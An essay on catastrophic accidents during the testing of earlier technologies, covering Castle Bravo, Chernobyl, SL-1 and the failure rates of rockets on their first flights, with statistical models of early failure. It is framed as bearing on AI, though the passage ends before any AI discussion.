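# Catastrophic accidents during the testing and development of earlier technologies, and what they imply for AI

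## What counts as a test-phase accident

Developers test new technologies before anyone relies on them. Engineers push prototypes towards their design limits, and drug companies give a new compound to a handful of volunteers before doctors prescribe it to thousands. Some of the worst accidents on record happened during this stage, which can seem safe because the machines are few and experts supervise them. This raises the question of whether the dangers of a new technology emerge gradually, in use, or whether its worst failure can come during development.

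The main cases are well known individually. Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in March 1954, was far more powerful than its designers had predicted and dropped fallout on islanders and a Japanese fishing crew. Two physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico died after separate experiments with the same ball of plutonium, in 1945 and 1946. SL-1, a small army reactor in Idaho, exploded in January 1961 and killed its crew of three. A fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts during a launch-pad rehearsal in January 1967. First human trials of new drugs put six healthy volunteers in intensive care in London in 2006 and killed one in Rennes, France, in 2016.

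The opposing expectation, learning from use, is that a technology's failures appear first in small, low-stakes uses and that people fix them before the stakes rise. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply a version of this to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They expect organisations to trust any system with consequential decisions only after it has proved reliable in less critical work.

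### Drawing the line

A test-phase accident happens while a technology is being designed, tested or prepared for use, rather than in routine use, when ordinary users operate the finished technology for its intended purpose. An airliner crash on a certification flight is a test-phase accident, but a crash of the same model two years later with passengers aboard is not, even if the same flaw caused both. The definition depends on what people were doing at the time rather than on where the fault originated, because so many faults enter at the design stage that a large share of all accidents would otherwise count as development accidents.

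*A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000), a record kept by the nuclear industry, divides 60 accidental chain reactions in nearly this way. Twenty-two happened in process plants, where staff handle uranium and plutonium and try to prevent any chain reaction. The other 38 happened during experiments or on research reactors, where staff start chain reactions on purpose. Process workers are seldom experts in the physics and may stand within arm's length of the material, while experimenters usually are experts and plan to have shielding or distance between themselves and the reaction. The two groups don't exactly match "routine use" and "test phase", because some research reactors had been working tools for years, and an accident on one of those is closer to routine use.

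A deliberate destructive test is not an accident, however violent it is. In July 1954 the operators of BORAX-I, a temporary research reactor in Idaho, had finished their programme and decided to destroy it to get one last set of measurements. They planned a power surge that would melt about 4 per cent of the fuel plates and expected it to release 80 megajoules, but it released 135. The steam explosion burst the tank, threw a one-ton control mechanism about 30 feet into the air and scattered pieces of fuel up to 200 feet away. The site was remote and nobody received any radiation.

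In that case, only the surplus energy was accidental. The safety margin is the gap between the worst outcome the planners allowed for and the outcome at which people come to harm. Here it consisted mostly of empty desert, and it held even though the prediction was off by more than two thirds. If people had been closer, the same error would have counted as a test-phase accident.

An accident caused by a manufacturing defect reveals little about the technology itself, because the design is sound and only one specimen is faulty. But the label can be misapplied to accidents that involve design flaws. In November 1975 a fuel channel failed and radioactivity escaped from a reactor at Leningrad, the first of the RBMK series (the large Soviet design, with graphite blocks and water cooling, that Chernobyl also used). The official cause was a manufacturing defect in the channel. A Soviet commission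 later found this "not very convincing", in a report annexed to the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), the revised account by safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The review that followed the Leningrad accident had dealt with the reactor's design, and the Kurchatov Institute, which did much of the scientific work on the RBMK, had asked for a faster emergency shutdown system, a design change that would not correct a manufacturing defect.

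Test-phase accidents also differ in whom they put at risk. Insiders work on the test or volunteer for it, while outsiders have no part in it and often do not know that it is happening. A technology can be deadly to one group and nearly harmless to the other. The 22 process-plant accidents killed nine people, but McLaughlin and colleagues found that only one gave members of the public a measurable dose of radiation, and that dose was small. They compare such accidents to small chemical explosions on a laboratory bench. That comparison would not fit a hydrogen bomb test, which can endanger outsiders as well.

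### Chain reactions and radiation dose

In fission, a heavy nucleus, usually of uranium-235 or plutonium-239, absorbs a neutron and splits. The split releases energy and two or three neutrons, which can go on to split other nuclei. The multiplication factor *k* is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out. If *k* is exactly 1, the reaction sustains itself and physicists call the assembly critical, which is the normal state of a running reactor. If *k* is above 1, the reaction grows. Adding material raises *k*, and so does surrounding the material with something that reflects escaping neutrons back in.

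How fast the reaction grows depends on the time ℓ that passes between one fission and the next. Power multiplies by *e* (about 2.7) in every interval

T = ℓ / (*k* − 1).

In a water-cooled reactor, a neutron lasts about a ten-thousandth of a second. If that lifetime alone determined how fast the power grew, then at *k* = 1.001 the interval T would be a tenth of a second. The power would rise about 22,000-fold in one second, too fast for anyone to operate the reactor.

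Reactors are controllable because a small share of the neutrons comes late. With uranium-235, the fragments of the split nucleus emit about 0.65 per cent of the neutrons seconds to minutes after the split. With plutonium, the share is about a third of that. As long as the reaction needs these delayed neutrons to keep going, it can grow only at their pace. At the same *k* of 1.001, the power now takes more than a minute to grow by a factor of *e*, which leaves time to push in control rods that absorb neutrons.

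This protection ends when the prompt neutrons, those released at the instant of fission, can sustain the reaction by themselves. The assembly is then prompt critical, and the short time ℓ determines how fast the reaction grows. Engineers call the distance from critical to prompt critical one dollar and divide it into a hundred cents. For uranium-235, a dollar is a change in *k* of about two thirds of one per cent. A sudden, unplanned rise in power is called an excursion. In a reactor or laboratory assembly, an excursion commonly ends by itself because the heat expands the metal or boils the water, which lowers *k*, but by then anyone standing close has already received the radiation.

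An accident at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland in September 1968 is one of the clearest examples of a test-phase accident, and it shows how small the margin can be between a planned burst and a damaging one. The US Army was testing a new reactor, designed to produce very short bursts of neutrons, before putting it into service. The crew planned a burst at about 8 cents of reactivity above prompt critical but got one at about 18. The burst was 3.6 times as energetic as planned and fused the central rings of the core together, though it injured nobody. Nobody had recognised that the rod that triggered each burst had its greatest effect slightly before it reached its seat. In earlier bursts the rod had apparently reached its seat before a stray neutron set off the reaction, so the good results up to then were partly luck.

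Fusion releases energy by joining light nuclei, in practice the heavy forms of hydrogen, but only at temperatures of tens of millions of degrees. A hydrogen bomb therefore uses a fission explosion to ignite its fusion fuel. A nuclear bomb's yield is the energy it releases, expressed as the mass of TNT that would release the same amount.

Radiation harms people through the energy that their tissue absorbs. Absorbed dose is measured in grays (one joule per kilogram) or, in older accident reports, in rads (a hundredth of a gray). The sievert (equal to 100 rem) adjusts the dose for the kind of radiation, since neutrons do more damage than gamma rays for the same energy. A dose of 4.5 gray warms the body by only about a thousandth of a degree, but it also kills the immature cells that renew particular tissues. The CDC's *Acute Radiation Syndrome*, a fact sheet for doctors from the US public health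 agency, gives the loss of these cells as the major cause of radiation sickness.

Radiation sickness begins at 1 to 2 gray received within a day, according to *Health Impacts from Acute Radiation Exposure* (2003), a report from PNNL, a US government laboratory. Around 4.5 gray kills half of people within 60 days if they get minimal medical care, and more than about 10 gray is likely to be fatal even with good care. ORISE, an American institute that trains doctors for radiation emergencies, puts the dose that kills half of untreated healthy young adults at roughly 3.5 to 4 gray.

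Individual cases vary widely around these figures. In 1958, six people at a research reactor in Vinca, Yugoslavia, received between 2 and 4.3 sieverts. One died, and the other five recovered from severe radiation sickness. At the Soviet plutonium works at Mayak in 1968, an operator survived about 7 sieverts but lost both legs and a hand. McLaughlin and colleagues report that his shift supervisor, who slipped back into the room against orders, received more than three times as much and died about a month later.

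### A working prototype and a test on a working plant

A prototype in daily operation is a borderline case. The SL-1 accident counts as a test-phase accident because the army was running the reactor to learn how such a design would behave at a remote base, even though it had been operating for about two years and its crew was reassembling it after routine maintenance. One rough check is whether anyone depended on the reactor's output. If SL-1 had stayed shut, the army would have lost data and training time, but no town would have lost power.

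Chernobyl is harder to classify because Unit 4 of the power station in Ukraine had been in commission for more than two years when it exploded during a test on 26 April 1986. According to the Hong Kong Observatory's *The Chernobyl accident*, the unit was due to shut down for maintenance, and the staff used the opportunity to test whether the turbine, still spinning after it lost its steam, could power the cooling system until the emergency generator started.

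The test plan specified a reactor power of 700 megawatts. The grid controller in Kiev asked for a delay, and the reactor ran at half power for hours. Shortly after midnight, the power dropped to 30 megawatts. The staff could raise it only to 200, with almost all the control rods out of the core, and they went ahead with the test at that level. The IAEA's advisers wrote that the staff "did not stop and think" but changed the test conditions on the spot.

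In an RBMK the cooling water absorbs neutrons, so *k* rises as the water turns to steam. With fuel as worn as in normal running, losing all the water would add four to five dollars of reactivity, several times the distance to prompt critical. As the turbine slowed, so did the pumps it was driving, and more of the water boiled. At 1:23:40 the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, which sent the control rods into the core. Below the part that absorbs neutrons, the rods had graphite sections, which pushed water out of the lower core and at first raised *k* there. Three seconds after the button was pressed, the instruments signalled a runaway. The advisers could not say for certain what started it, but they thought the rods had probably contributed decisively.

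There is a good case for calling Chernobyl a test-phase accident, because the 1986 test can be seen as unfinished development work at a working power station. The Soviet commission held that such a test should be part of the checks before a plant starts operating, but Unit 4 had entered service in December 1983 without it. Staff had tried the idea on Unit 3 in 1982, but the turbine could not supply the required current for long enough. They tried again with improved equipment in 1984 and 1985.

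But the danger lay in the reactor, which the staff were not testing. The IAEA's advisers named other events, including a pump failure and a broken fuel channel, that could have started an almost identical accident with no test in progress. There had also been warnings from ordinary operation. The 1975 accident at Leningrad was followed by a fuel failure at Chernobyl's own Unit 1 in 1982, and in 1983 engineers at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania discovered that the shutdown rods could briefly raise the power. The chief designer informed the other plants of this and said he would change the design, but he did not.

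I would not put Chernobyl in either class. Its toll could outweigh every other entry in whichever column included it, so a table of deaths should give the total with and without it. Chernobyl is also an awkward case for the view that people learn to make a technology safe by using it. Smaller failures came first, over ten years, much as one would expect on that view, and they pointed to the faults behind the accident. But the people who could have corrected the design knew of them and left it unchanged.

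## Why the first trials of a new system carry more risk than later ones

The first trial of a new design is often the first time anyone sees the whole system run. Until then, the team has only calculations, tests of separate parts and experience with older designs to go on. The people responsible for RBMK reactors, by contrast, had ten years of smaller failures to learn from before one exploded at Chernobyl.

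### From a wrong prediction to an injury

Designers predict how a new system will behave using equations, computer code and assumptions about materials and people. Errors in any of these can stay hidden until someone runs the system. *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* (Cross and Vesely, 2018) reports that new rockets have failed on early flights much more often than standard risk calculations predicted. Those calculations describe a mature rocket, after testing and flying have exposed most of its design faults. A rocket on its first flight still has design errors, lapses in quality control, installation mistakes and faults that appear only when all the parts run together, and it can be ten times as likely to fail as the same rocket at maturity. Williams, Ross and Nieberding, writing for NASA, traced past launch failures mainly to faulty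 human interactions rather than unreliable components, so calculating a rocket's reliability from that of its parts will tend to overestimate it.

A wrong model is more dangerous when the safeguards are based on it. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that an explosion will be much larger than predicted, and a one in ten chance that the barrier around it is too weak. If the two are independent, both happen in one trial out of a hundred. But if the engineers chose the thickness of the barrier from the predicted size of the explosion, an explosion much larger than predicted will probably break the barrier too, and the chance of disaster rises to nearly one in ten. At BORAX-I, the site was remote enough to make up for the planners' error.

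Testers also work deliberately in conditions that ordinary users avoid. Flight tests set the limits for ordinary pilots, so somebody has to fly near those limits first. The crew at Aberdeen likewise took their reactor past prompt critical on purpose. Close to a limit, even a small error can cause damage.

Early trials may also put people closer to danger with fewer safeguards. A team that needs an apparatus for only a few runs may build it from what is at hand, without the interlocks and automatic shut-offs of a finished product. Somebody may then have to stand beside it to adjust a part or read a gauge. Other tests include people by design, such as the Apollo 1 crew in their capsule or the volunteers in a drug trial. These conditions do not always make a failure more likely, but they expose people to harm when one happens.

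### Two models of early failure

The oldest way to put a number on an untried system is the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the eighteenth century. Suppose that a system has a fixed but unknown chance *q* of failing at each trial, and that before the first trial every value of *q* from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. Statisticians call this starting point a uniform prior. Each success then counts against the high values of *q*. After *n* successes and no failures, the weight on each value is proportional to (1 − *q*)ⁿ, and the average of *q* under those weights is

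P(next trial fails) = 1 / (*n* + 2).

This gives 1/2 for the first trial, 1/12 after ten successes and 1/102 after a hundred.

Engineers always know more than a uniform prior implies, and other starting points are possible. The FAA's *Probability of Failure Analysis*, draft guidance from the US aviation regulator, uses a Jeffreys prior to compare groups of rockets. This prior puts more weight on very safe and very unsafe designs. The chance of failure after *n* successes is then 1/(2*n* + 2), which is 1/2 at the start and 1/22 after ten successes. Cross and Vesely start from the historical record instead. For a hypothetical two-stage rocket, they estimate a 13.4 per cent chance of failure on the first flight, 7 per cent after one success and 1.3 per cent after ten. Their figures closely fit 0.147/(*n* + 1.1), so they fall in much the same way as Laplace's, but from a lower start.

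In Laplace's model, a system's chance of failure stays the same from trial to trial. Only the estimate of that chance changes, and it rises if the system fails. If developers never repaired or abandoned a design, the hundredth trial would fail as often as the first across many designs. Laplace's rule is a good reason to distrust an untried system, but it doesn't by itself explain why later trials in general should be safer.

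Reliability growth models add the missing piece, which is that people find faults and fix them. In 1964 James Duane, an engineer at General Electric, described a regular pattern in several machines under development: on logarithmic scales, the average failure rate fell along a straight line as operating hours built up. Larry Crow, at the US Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity (AMSAA), later turned the pattern into a statistical model, now known as Crow-AMSAA. The expected number of failures up to time *t*, or up to trial *t*, is

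N(*t*) = λ*t*^β.

Here λ sets the overall level of failures and β describes the trend. The failure rate stays constant if β is 1, falls if β is below 1, and rises if β is above 1. With β = 0.5, the expected total grows as the square root of the number of trials. Over a hundred trials, the first trial then accounts for a tenth of the expected failures and the first 25 for half. The expected number of failures in the hundredth trial is about a twentieth of the number in the first.

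### The record of new rockets

Rockets are a good test of these models because each launch is a separate trial that is hard to hide, and databases record successes as well as failures. The Aerospace Corporation, an American research organisation, lists reliability growth among the most significant factors in its analysis of launch records. Seradata, a company that keeps a launch database, published the most recent count of first flights in *ISAR Spectrum maiden failure* (2025). The count covers rockets introduced from 2010 to March 2025.

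| Flight | Failures | Observed rate | Power law with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18 of 40 | 45% | 45% (set to match) |
| Second | 7 of 26 | 27% | 19% |
| Third | 1 of 18 | 6% | 14% |
| Fourth | 2 of 13 | 15% | 12% |
| Fifth | 0 of 12 | 0% | 11% |

With λ set to match the first flights, the power law predicts about ten failures on the second to fifth flights combined, which matches the ten that occurred. Ten failures are too few to rule out other values of β, but a constant failure rate of 45 per cent would have produced about 31.

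Some of the decline could come from companies abandoning their bad rockets, leaving better ones in the later rows. Seradata names 39 of the 40 rockets, so we can follow them individually. Of the 26 that flew at least twice, 13 failed on their first flight and 7 on their second. Abandonment can't explain that difference, because both counts cover the same rockets. Repairs probably do explain it. Eight rockets went from failure to success and two went from success to failure. If improvement and decline were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in nine, so this evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive.

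The rule of succession does worse. Thirty-six of the flights came after an unbroken run of one to four successes. With a uniform prior, the rule predicts about nine failures among them, but there were three. Its estimate of 1/2 for the first flight is close to the observed rate, but its estimated chance of failure then falls too slowly with each success, because a rocket that has flown successfully once was usually built by people who already knew a great deal.

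Older counts give similar failure rates for first flights. Seradata's *Analysis and Data* (2013) found 11 failures in 22 first flights since 1990. Only 3 of the 10 since 2000 had failed. The article took this as a sign that new rockets were becoming more reliable, but the 45 per cent failure rate in the later count does not support that. The Space Review's *First flight facts* counted 14 failures in 29 first flights between 1980 and March 2002. For at least the first eight launches, the failure rate of new rockets was at least twice the average for all launches, which was about 6 per cent.

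The developer's experience makes a large difference to the risk. In The Space Review's count, established companies failed on 33 per cent of first flights and newcomers on 73 per cent. Newcomers' third flights were about as reliable as established companies' first ones, but The Space Review attributes this as much to failed companies disappearing as to the survivors learning. Cross and Vesely looked only at experienced American developers and counted substantially modified versions of old rockets as new. They found that 15 of 151 first and second flights failed, about one in ten. "New" therefore covers a wide range of systems, and a design with few new parts starts with a much lower risk of failure.

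Ground testing can find some of the defects that early flights would otherwise reveal. Cross and Vesely suggest that finding and correcting every hidden defect before launch would be worth about ten flights of experience. Some companies instead launch early to find out what breaks, and the FAA notes that their rockets generally fail more often at first. Part of the high failure rate on first flights therefore comes from companies choosing to find faults in flight rather than on the ground.

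Jonathan's Space Pages' *Satellite statistics*, a running catalogue of launches, records 329 attempts to reach orbit in 2025, of which 321 succeeded. The failure rate was therefore about 2 per cent for new and established rockets combined. *Analysis of the Causes and Consequences of Launch Failures* (Todd, Feast and colleagues, 2024) covers a longer period, and reports a failure rate above 5 per cent with no significant improvement in fifty years. One possible reason is that new designs keep entering service and each goes through its own early failures.

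### When an early failure is catastrophic

Both models predict that failures will cluster early, but neither includes a measure of harm. Early failures can happen without a disaster, as they did in two rocket launches in 2025. In July, the first Australian-made orbital rocket to launch from Australia crashed after 14 seconds of flight, and nobody was hurt, according to Live Science's *After 54-year wait, Australia's first attempt at an orbital rocket crashes*. In March, the German rocket Spectrum began to swing out of control soon after leaving its pad in Norway. An automatic safety system shut down the engines, and the rocket fell into the sea.

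Launch regulators also assume that a new rocket may well fail. Under the FAA's draft guidance, a developer whose rocket has flown no more than once must base its failure estimate on what happened to similar rockets. The developer may calculate the estimate from the rocket's individual parts only if the result is consistent with that history. An over-optimistic design calculation therefore can't by itself determine how much protection the public gets.

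With many technologies, testers can also limit the danger by starting with a small hazard. Michael O'Connor, a former US Air Force flight test engineer, says testers begin in the conditions where they most trust the design. They taxi the aircraft slowly, then fast, and the first flight is often only a take-off, a short circuit and a landing. They then extend the limits of speed and height step by step. Drug trials likewise begin with low doses.

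An invented example shows how much starting small can help. Suppose a failure at full size would kill 1,000 people, and a team runs four trials with the failure rates in the last column of the table, from 45 down to 12 per cent. If all four trials are at full size, the expected toll is about 900 deaths. If the team starts at a size that could kill one person and increases it tenfold each time, the expected toll falls to about 137. Around 120 of those deaths come from the last trial, which is still at full size. The calculation assumes that everything the team learns at a small size still applies at a larger one.

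That assumption can fail when the system changes between trials. The FAA treats a large upgrade as a reason to give a rocket's earlier flights less weight, on a scale from 1 down to 0. Its examples are the upgrades from Falcon 1 to Falcon 9 and then to a later version of Falcon 9. In Laplace's formula, this means using a smaller *n*. If a team makes a big change after ten good trials, the risk of its next trial is somewhere between that of a first trial and that of an eleventh, and the team may not know where in that range it falls.

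Early failures are most likely to be catastrophic when the hazard cannot be reproduced on a small scale and people are close enough to be harmed. Even a modest hydrogen bomb test is enormous, and near prompt criticality, a tiny increase in the neutron multiplication factor *k* can turn a controllable nuclear reaction into a runaway one. In these cases, developers have to take the full risk while their model of the system is still largely untested.

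### Failures in old systems, and the failures people remember

Systems can still fail after long service. The FAA describes the failure rate of reused rocket hardware as a bathtub curve, high at first, then flat, then rising again as parts wear out. India's PSLV, which first flew in 1993 and became the workhorse of the country's space programme, recently failed twice in a row, according to The Space Review's *Wishing for rockets to resume launches*.

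Success can also make people careless about warnings. The space shuttle had flown 24 times by January 1986. Engineers had found eroded seals in the boosters after several of those flights, and managers had come to accept the damage. On the next flight a seal failed and Challenger broke up, killing all seven people aboard. The physicist Richard Feynman reported during the inquiry that NASA's managers had put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight. An estimate using the rule of succession, based only on the 24 earlier flights without a loss, would have been 1 in 26.

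Vulcan, a newer rocket, shows that a record of successes can hide a fault even within a rocket's first few flights. Smith (2026), in *Vulcan's Return-to-Flight Fails*, calls its first flight a great success, but booster nozzles malfunctioned on the second and fourth. Both times the rocket's core made up the lost thrust and delivered the payload, so Seradata's table lists the second flight as a success. The fifth flight, on 15 November 2026, lost 40 satellites for reasons not yet known. Vulcan is a counterexample to the idea that the first trial is the worst, though five flights is still early in a rocket's life.

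In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the sociologist Charles Perrow objected more generally that some systems will have serious accidents sooner or later, whatever their age. He argued that this happens when a system has both interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that the parts affect one another in so many ways that two or three minor faults can combine into a failure that designers didn't foresee and operators can't follow. Tight coupling means that each step quickly triggers the next with little slack, so the staff can't halt the sequence while they work out what is wrong. Perrow also held that extra safety devices can increase the danger because they add connections.

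If Perrow is right, β in the power law would stay close to 1 for this kind of accident, because there are too many possible combinations for people to find and fix one at a time. Early failures could still cluster, since a new system has ordinary undiscovered faults as well as the unforeseeable combinations. The damaged reactor at Three Mile Island, Perrow's leading example, had been in commercial service for only three months. The theory is hard to test because it predicts that accidents will happen but not how often.

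Famous accidents can show how an early trial becomes deadly, but not how often that happens. Castle Bravo, SL-1 and Apollo 1 are well known because of the people they harmed, while most first trials that went to plan, or failed harmlessly, are forgotten. McLaughlin and colleagues list 38 accidents in experiments and research reactors, but calculating a rate would also require the number of experiments that ended safely. Some failures also get more attention than others. Nearly half of all new rockets fail on their first flight, but Seradata thought that Spectrum's crash made international news largely because of the fireball against an Arctic landscape.

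Launch databases avoid most of this bias because they include uneventful flights, but they count only flights and so leave out accidents during ground tests. They record the first flight of Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket, in January 2025, as a success, but a count of flights omits a May 2026 accident in which, The Space Review reports, a New Glenn exploded during an engine test on the ground and seriously damaged its launch pad.

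## A wrong prediction in the Castle Bravo bomb test

An American task force set off the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll, in the Marshall Islands, on 1 March 1954. The United States had only one earlier explosion of comparable size to learn from, the Ivy Mike test of November 1952, which had a yield of 10.4 megatons (million tons of TNT). Mike was a refrigerated device that weighed 80,000 pounds and filled a three-storey building. Bravo weighed about 23,500 pounds, light enough for a bomber to carry, because its designers had switched to a solid fuel.

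### The yield

Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the bomb, gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons, while Brookings' *Castle Bravo* (2014) gives 5 to 6. The actual yield was 15 megatons, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

The designers misjudged the bomb's fuel, a compound of lithium and deuterium (heavy hydrogen). When a neutron hits a nucleus of lithium-6, the nucleus splits into helium and tritium, an even heavier form of hydrogen. Tritium fuses readily with deuterium, releasing much energy and another neutron. Only 40 per cent of the lithium in the bomb was lithium-6. The rest was lithium-7, which the designers assumed would not react. But neutrons from fusion are fast enough to split lithium-7 as well, so it also served as fuel. The National Interest's *America’s Most Powerful Nuclear Weapon Almost Killed The People Who Helped Build It* describes the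 extra tritium this produced as a bonus.

The same assumption made the prediction for Castle Romeo, the next test, too low. Romeo yielded 11 megatons, triple the forecast, according to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article about attempts to stop a particle collider.

The designers had not ruled out 15 megatons, however. *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), a history based on the task force's records, cites a radio message sent from Los Alamos on 18 February that gave 15 megatons as an upper limit, "not expected but should be allowed for in safety considerations". Kunkle and Ristvet worked for Los Alamos and for a US defence agency, so they have an interest in how the test looks, but they name the document. They also report that the task force planned to protect people against the maximum yield and property against the most probable one. William Ogle, who led the scientific group,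 had told his staff in December to plan for a limit above 15 megatons.

That precaution worked against the blast. The distance at which an explosion does a given amount of blast damage grows with the cube root of its yield, because the energy spreads through a volume. For Bravo the factor was

(15 / 6)^(1/3) ≈ 1.36.

A ship 41 miles from the actual explosion therefore took about the same blast as one 30 miles from the predicted explosion would have. The larger ships were at least 30 miles away and the smaller ones at least 50. Kunkle and Ristvet think Ogle's caution may have prevented immediate deaths.

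Fallout is the radioactive dust that an explosion throws up. How far it travels depends on the height of the cloud, the size of the grains and the wind, so it does not follow the cube-root rule. Bravo's fallout spread over about 7,000 square miles. A circle of that area would have a radius of 47 miles, but the wind stretched the fallout into a long plume. People on Utirik Atoll, more than 300 miles from Bikini, received a measurable dose.

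### How the planners drew the danger zone

The official Danger Area was a rectangle about 335 miles long and 150 miles wide. According to Kunkle and Ristvet, it was meant to keep foreign observers from learning the bombs' yields and had little to do with radiation. The navy first planned to put the eastern edge 60 nautical miles from Bikini. That would have cut off the people of Rongelap Atoll from Ailinginae, where they fished and gathered breadfruit, so the navy moved the edge to just west of Ailinginae, which left both atolls outside the Danger Area.

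For radiation, the task force drew a separate zone before each test. Its staff estimated where the dust would start, how fast it would fall and where the winds would carry it on the way down. They assumed a rate of fall of 5,000 feet an hour. Since they had little experience of large explosions near the ground, they added three margins:

- They counted 12 hours of fallout, although past tests suggested that 6 would be enough.
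- They included grains as small as 70 micrometres across, where earlier studies had stopped at 100. This doubled the area of the zone.
- They widened the zone by 15 degrees on each side, where the usual allowance was 10.

Rongelap Island ended up about 40 miles outside the zone.

The margins did not help enough because the planners based their prediction on the wrong initial cloud. They assumed a column 15 miles wide that ended at the bottom of the stratosphere, about 60,000 feet up. They thought debris above that height would stay aloft or take at least 12 hours to come down, by which time it would have spread out and lost much of its radioactivity.

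The fireball lifted ten million tons of pulverised coral, much of it into the stratosphere. The cloud reached 115,000 feet and spread about 100 miles wide. Some of the grains later found on Rongelap Atoll, 110 miles from the explosion, were half a millimetre across. As the historian Alex Wellerstein explains in Popular Mechanics' *How a U.S. Bomb Test Became a Nuclear Disaster* (2026), such large grains fell sooner than expected, while still highly radioactive. The first reached Rongelap within five hours.

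### Warnings before the test

The planners' confidence came largely from the Ivy Mike test. Scientists had accounted for only about 5 per cent of Mike's debris, and many concluded that the rest was trapped in the stratosphere. *Castle Bravo at 60* (Wellerstein, 2014) offers a simpler explanation, which is that the wind had carried most of the debris north over open sea, where nobody was measuring.

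Some scientists saw this problem before the Bravo test. Harold Plank, who had directed the aircraft that sampled Mike's cloud, reported possible fallout from its upper part in July 1953. In December, participants at a meeting on worldwide fallout concluded that if Mike's debris had come down, no measurement would have detected it. Thomas Shipman, head of the health division at Los Alamos, wrote that year that nobody could be sure that fallout from such large bombs would miss inhabited islands. The task force did not treat trapping in the stratosphere as proven, but its staff thought the question had no practical importance because they expected any dust from that height to arrive late and be only weakly radioactive.

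Precautions decreased as the bombs became more powerful. In 1946 the navy moved the people of Rongelap away before it tested two fission bombs at Bikini. In 1952 the task force took the people of Ujelang, the nearest inhabited atoll, aboard a ship before it fired Mike. For the Castle tests, the planners wanted to avoid evacuations altogether because budgets had been cut, the navy's Pacific command thought evacuation politically undesirable, and Mike's seemingly harmless fallout had made the earlier fears look unrealistic.

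It is doubtful that a 1951 surface explosion in Nevada gave warning of Bravo's fallout. After the Bravo test, an air force officer, Norair Lulejian, wrote that anyone who had simply scaled up the fallout from the Nevada explosion would have seen that Rongelap was in the path and called off the shot. Kunkle and Ristvet reply that a navy laboratory did scale it up, months before the test, and its results put the inhabited atolls far from danger. The Nevada bomb yielded the equivalent of 1,100 tons of TNT, and Bravo was nearly 14,000 times larger. An extrapolation over that range probably could not have settled the question either way.

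The last warning came at the midnight briefing before the test, when forecasters described the winds between 5,000 and 15,000 feet as light and variable. Their worst case was a breeze towards Rongelap, which they estimated would take 12 to 15 hours to carry fallout there. The officers discussed Rongelap by name and judged it safe, but they considered the outlook for Bikini itself unfavourable and moved the smaller ships farther out. General Percy Clarkson, the commander, and Alvin Graves, the scientific director, then let the test go ahead.

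The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Castle Bravo* (2017) presents this as a decision to continue despite an increased risk to inhabited islands. The briefing record supports a narrower criticism, that the commanders knew some of the wind might blow towards Rongelap and relied on a travel time that nobody had checked against a large explosion on a reef.

### The people in the fallout

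White powder was falling on Rongelap when the schoolteacher sent his pupils home at 11.30 am. It whitened people's hair and stuck to their skin, and children played in it. The Americans had told the island's leaders that tests were coming but not what to do about fallout. Jabwe, the local health practitioner, guessed what the powder was and stopped people drinking from the wells and cisterns.

Kunkle and Ristvet give the following estimates of the dose from radiation outside the body. One roentgen, an older unit, gives soft tissue a dose of roughly a hundredth of a gray.

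| Place | People | Estimated dose (roentgens) | Hours from explosion to departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rongelap Island | 64 | 130 | 53 |
| Ailinginae Atoll | 18 | 80 | 59 |
| Rongerik Atoll (US servicemen) | 28 | 78 | 34 |
| Utirik Atoll | 154 | 17 | 78 |
| Ailuk Atoll | 401 (listed population) | 13 (lifetime) | Not evacuated |

The people on Rongelap Island received about 1.3 gray of radiation, within the range where radiation sickness begins. Radioactive material that they swallowed or breathed in added to that dose. Some had nausea and a burning feeling in their skin and eyes. Over the following weeks their blood counts fell, some lost hair, and burns appeared where fallout had lain on their skin. Their blood counts began to recover in April.

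The commanders did not evacuate the people of Ailuk, although two ships were available and the expected dose was well above the 3.9 roentgens normally allowed for the task force's own staff. Kunkle and Ristvet suggest that the commanders feared a fatal accident in an improvised evacuation through the surf, but concede that the decision may have been wrong.

A Japanese tuna boat, the Lucky Dragon, was fishing about 85 miles east of the explosion and, by Kunkle and Ristvet's account, some 25 miles outside the Danger Area. Aircraft had searched the area by radar before the test but had not found the boat. Fallout reached it about an hour and a half after the explosion, exposing all 23 men aboard. Radiation from the residue left on the boat when it docked implies a dose of about 100 roentgens, and the crew's survival implies less than 500.

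The radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. Brookings attributes his death to acute radiation poisoning, while Kunkle and Ristvet attribute it to an infection. They report that American doctors suspected that his treatment was to blame, which included at least 73 transfusions of blood and plasma. Even if those doctors were right, he was in hospital because of the fallout.

Cancers appeared much later, and nobody can tell which of them the fallout caused. According to the museum, the US National Cancer Institute estimated in 2010 that fallout might account for as much as 1.6 per cent of all cancers among Marshall Islanders alive between 1948 and 1970, or about 170 cases. For the 82 people exposed on Rongelap and Ailinginae, the projected share was 55 per cent. These figures cover all the American tests in the islands, but the institute found that essentially all of the dose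 in the northern atolls came from Bravo.

Harm to the thyroid, which absorbs radioactive iodine from contaminated food and water, was similarly concentrated. Kunkle and Ristvet reanalysed a survey made about thirty years after the test, in which doctors had felt for thyroid lumps. The doctors found them in 37 per cent of the Rongelap group and about 6 per cent of people from less contaminated atolls. Kunkle and Ristvet estimate that fallout caused about 25 of the survey's 142 cases, 14 of them among Rongelap people.

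### How much of the harm came from the yield

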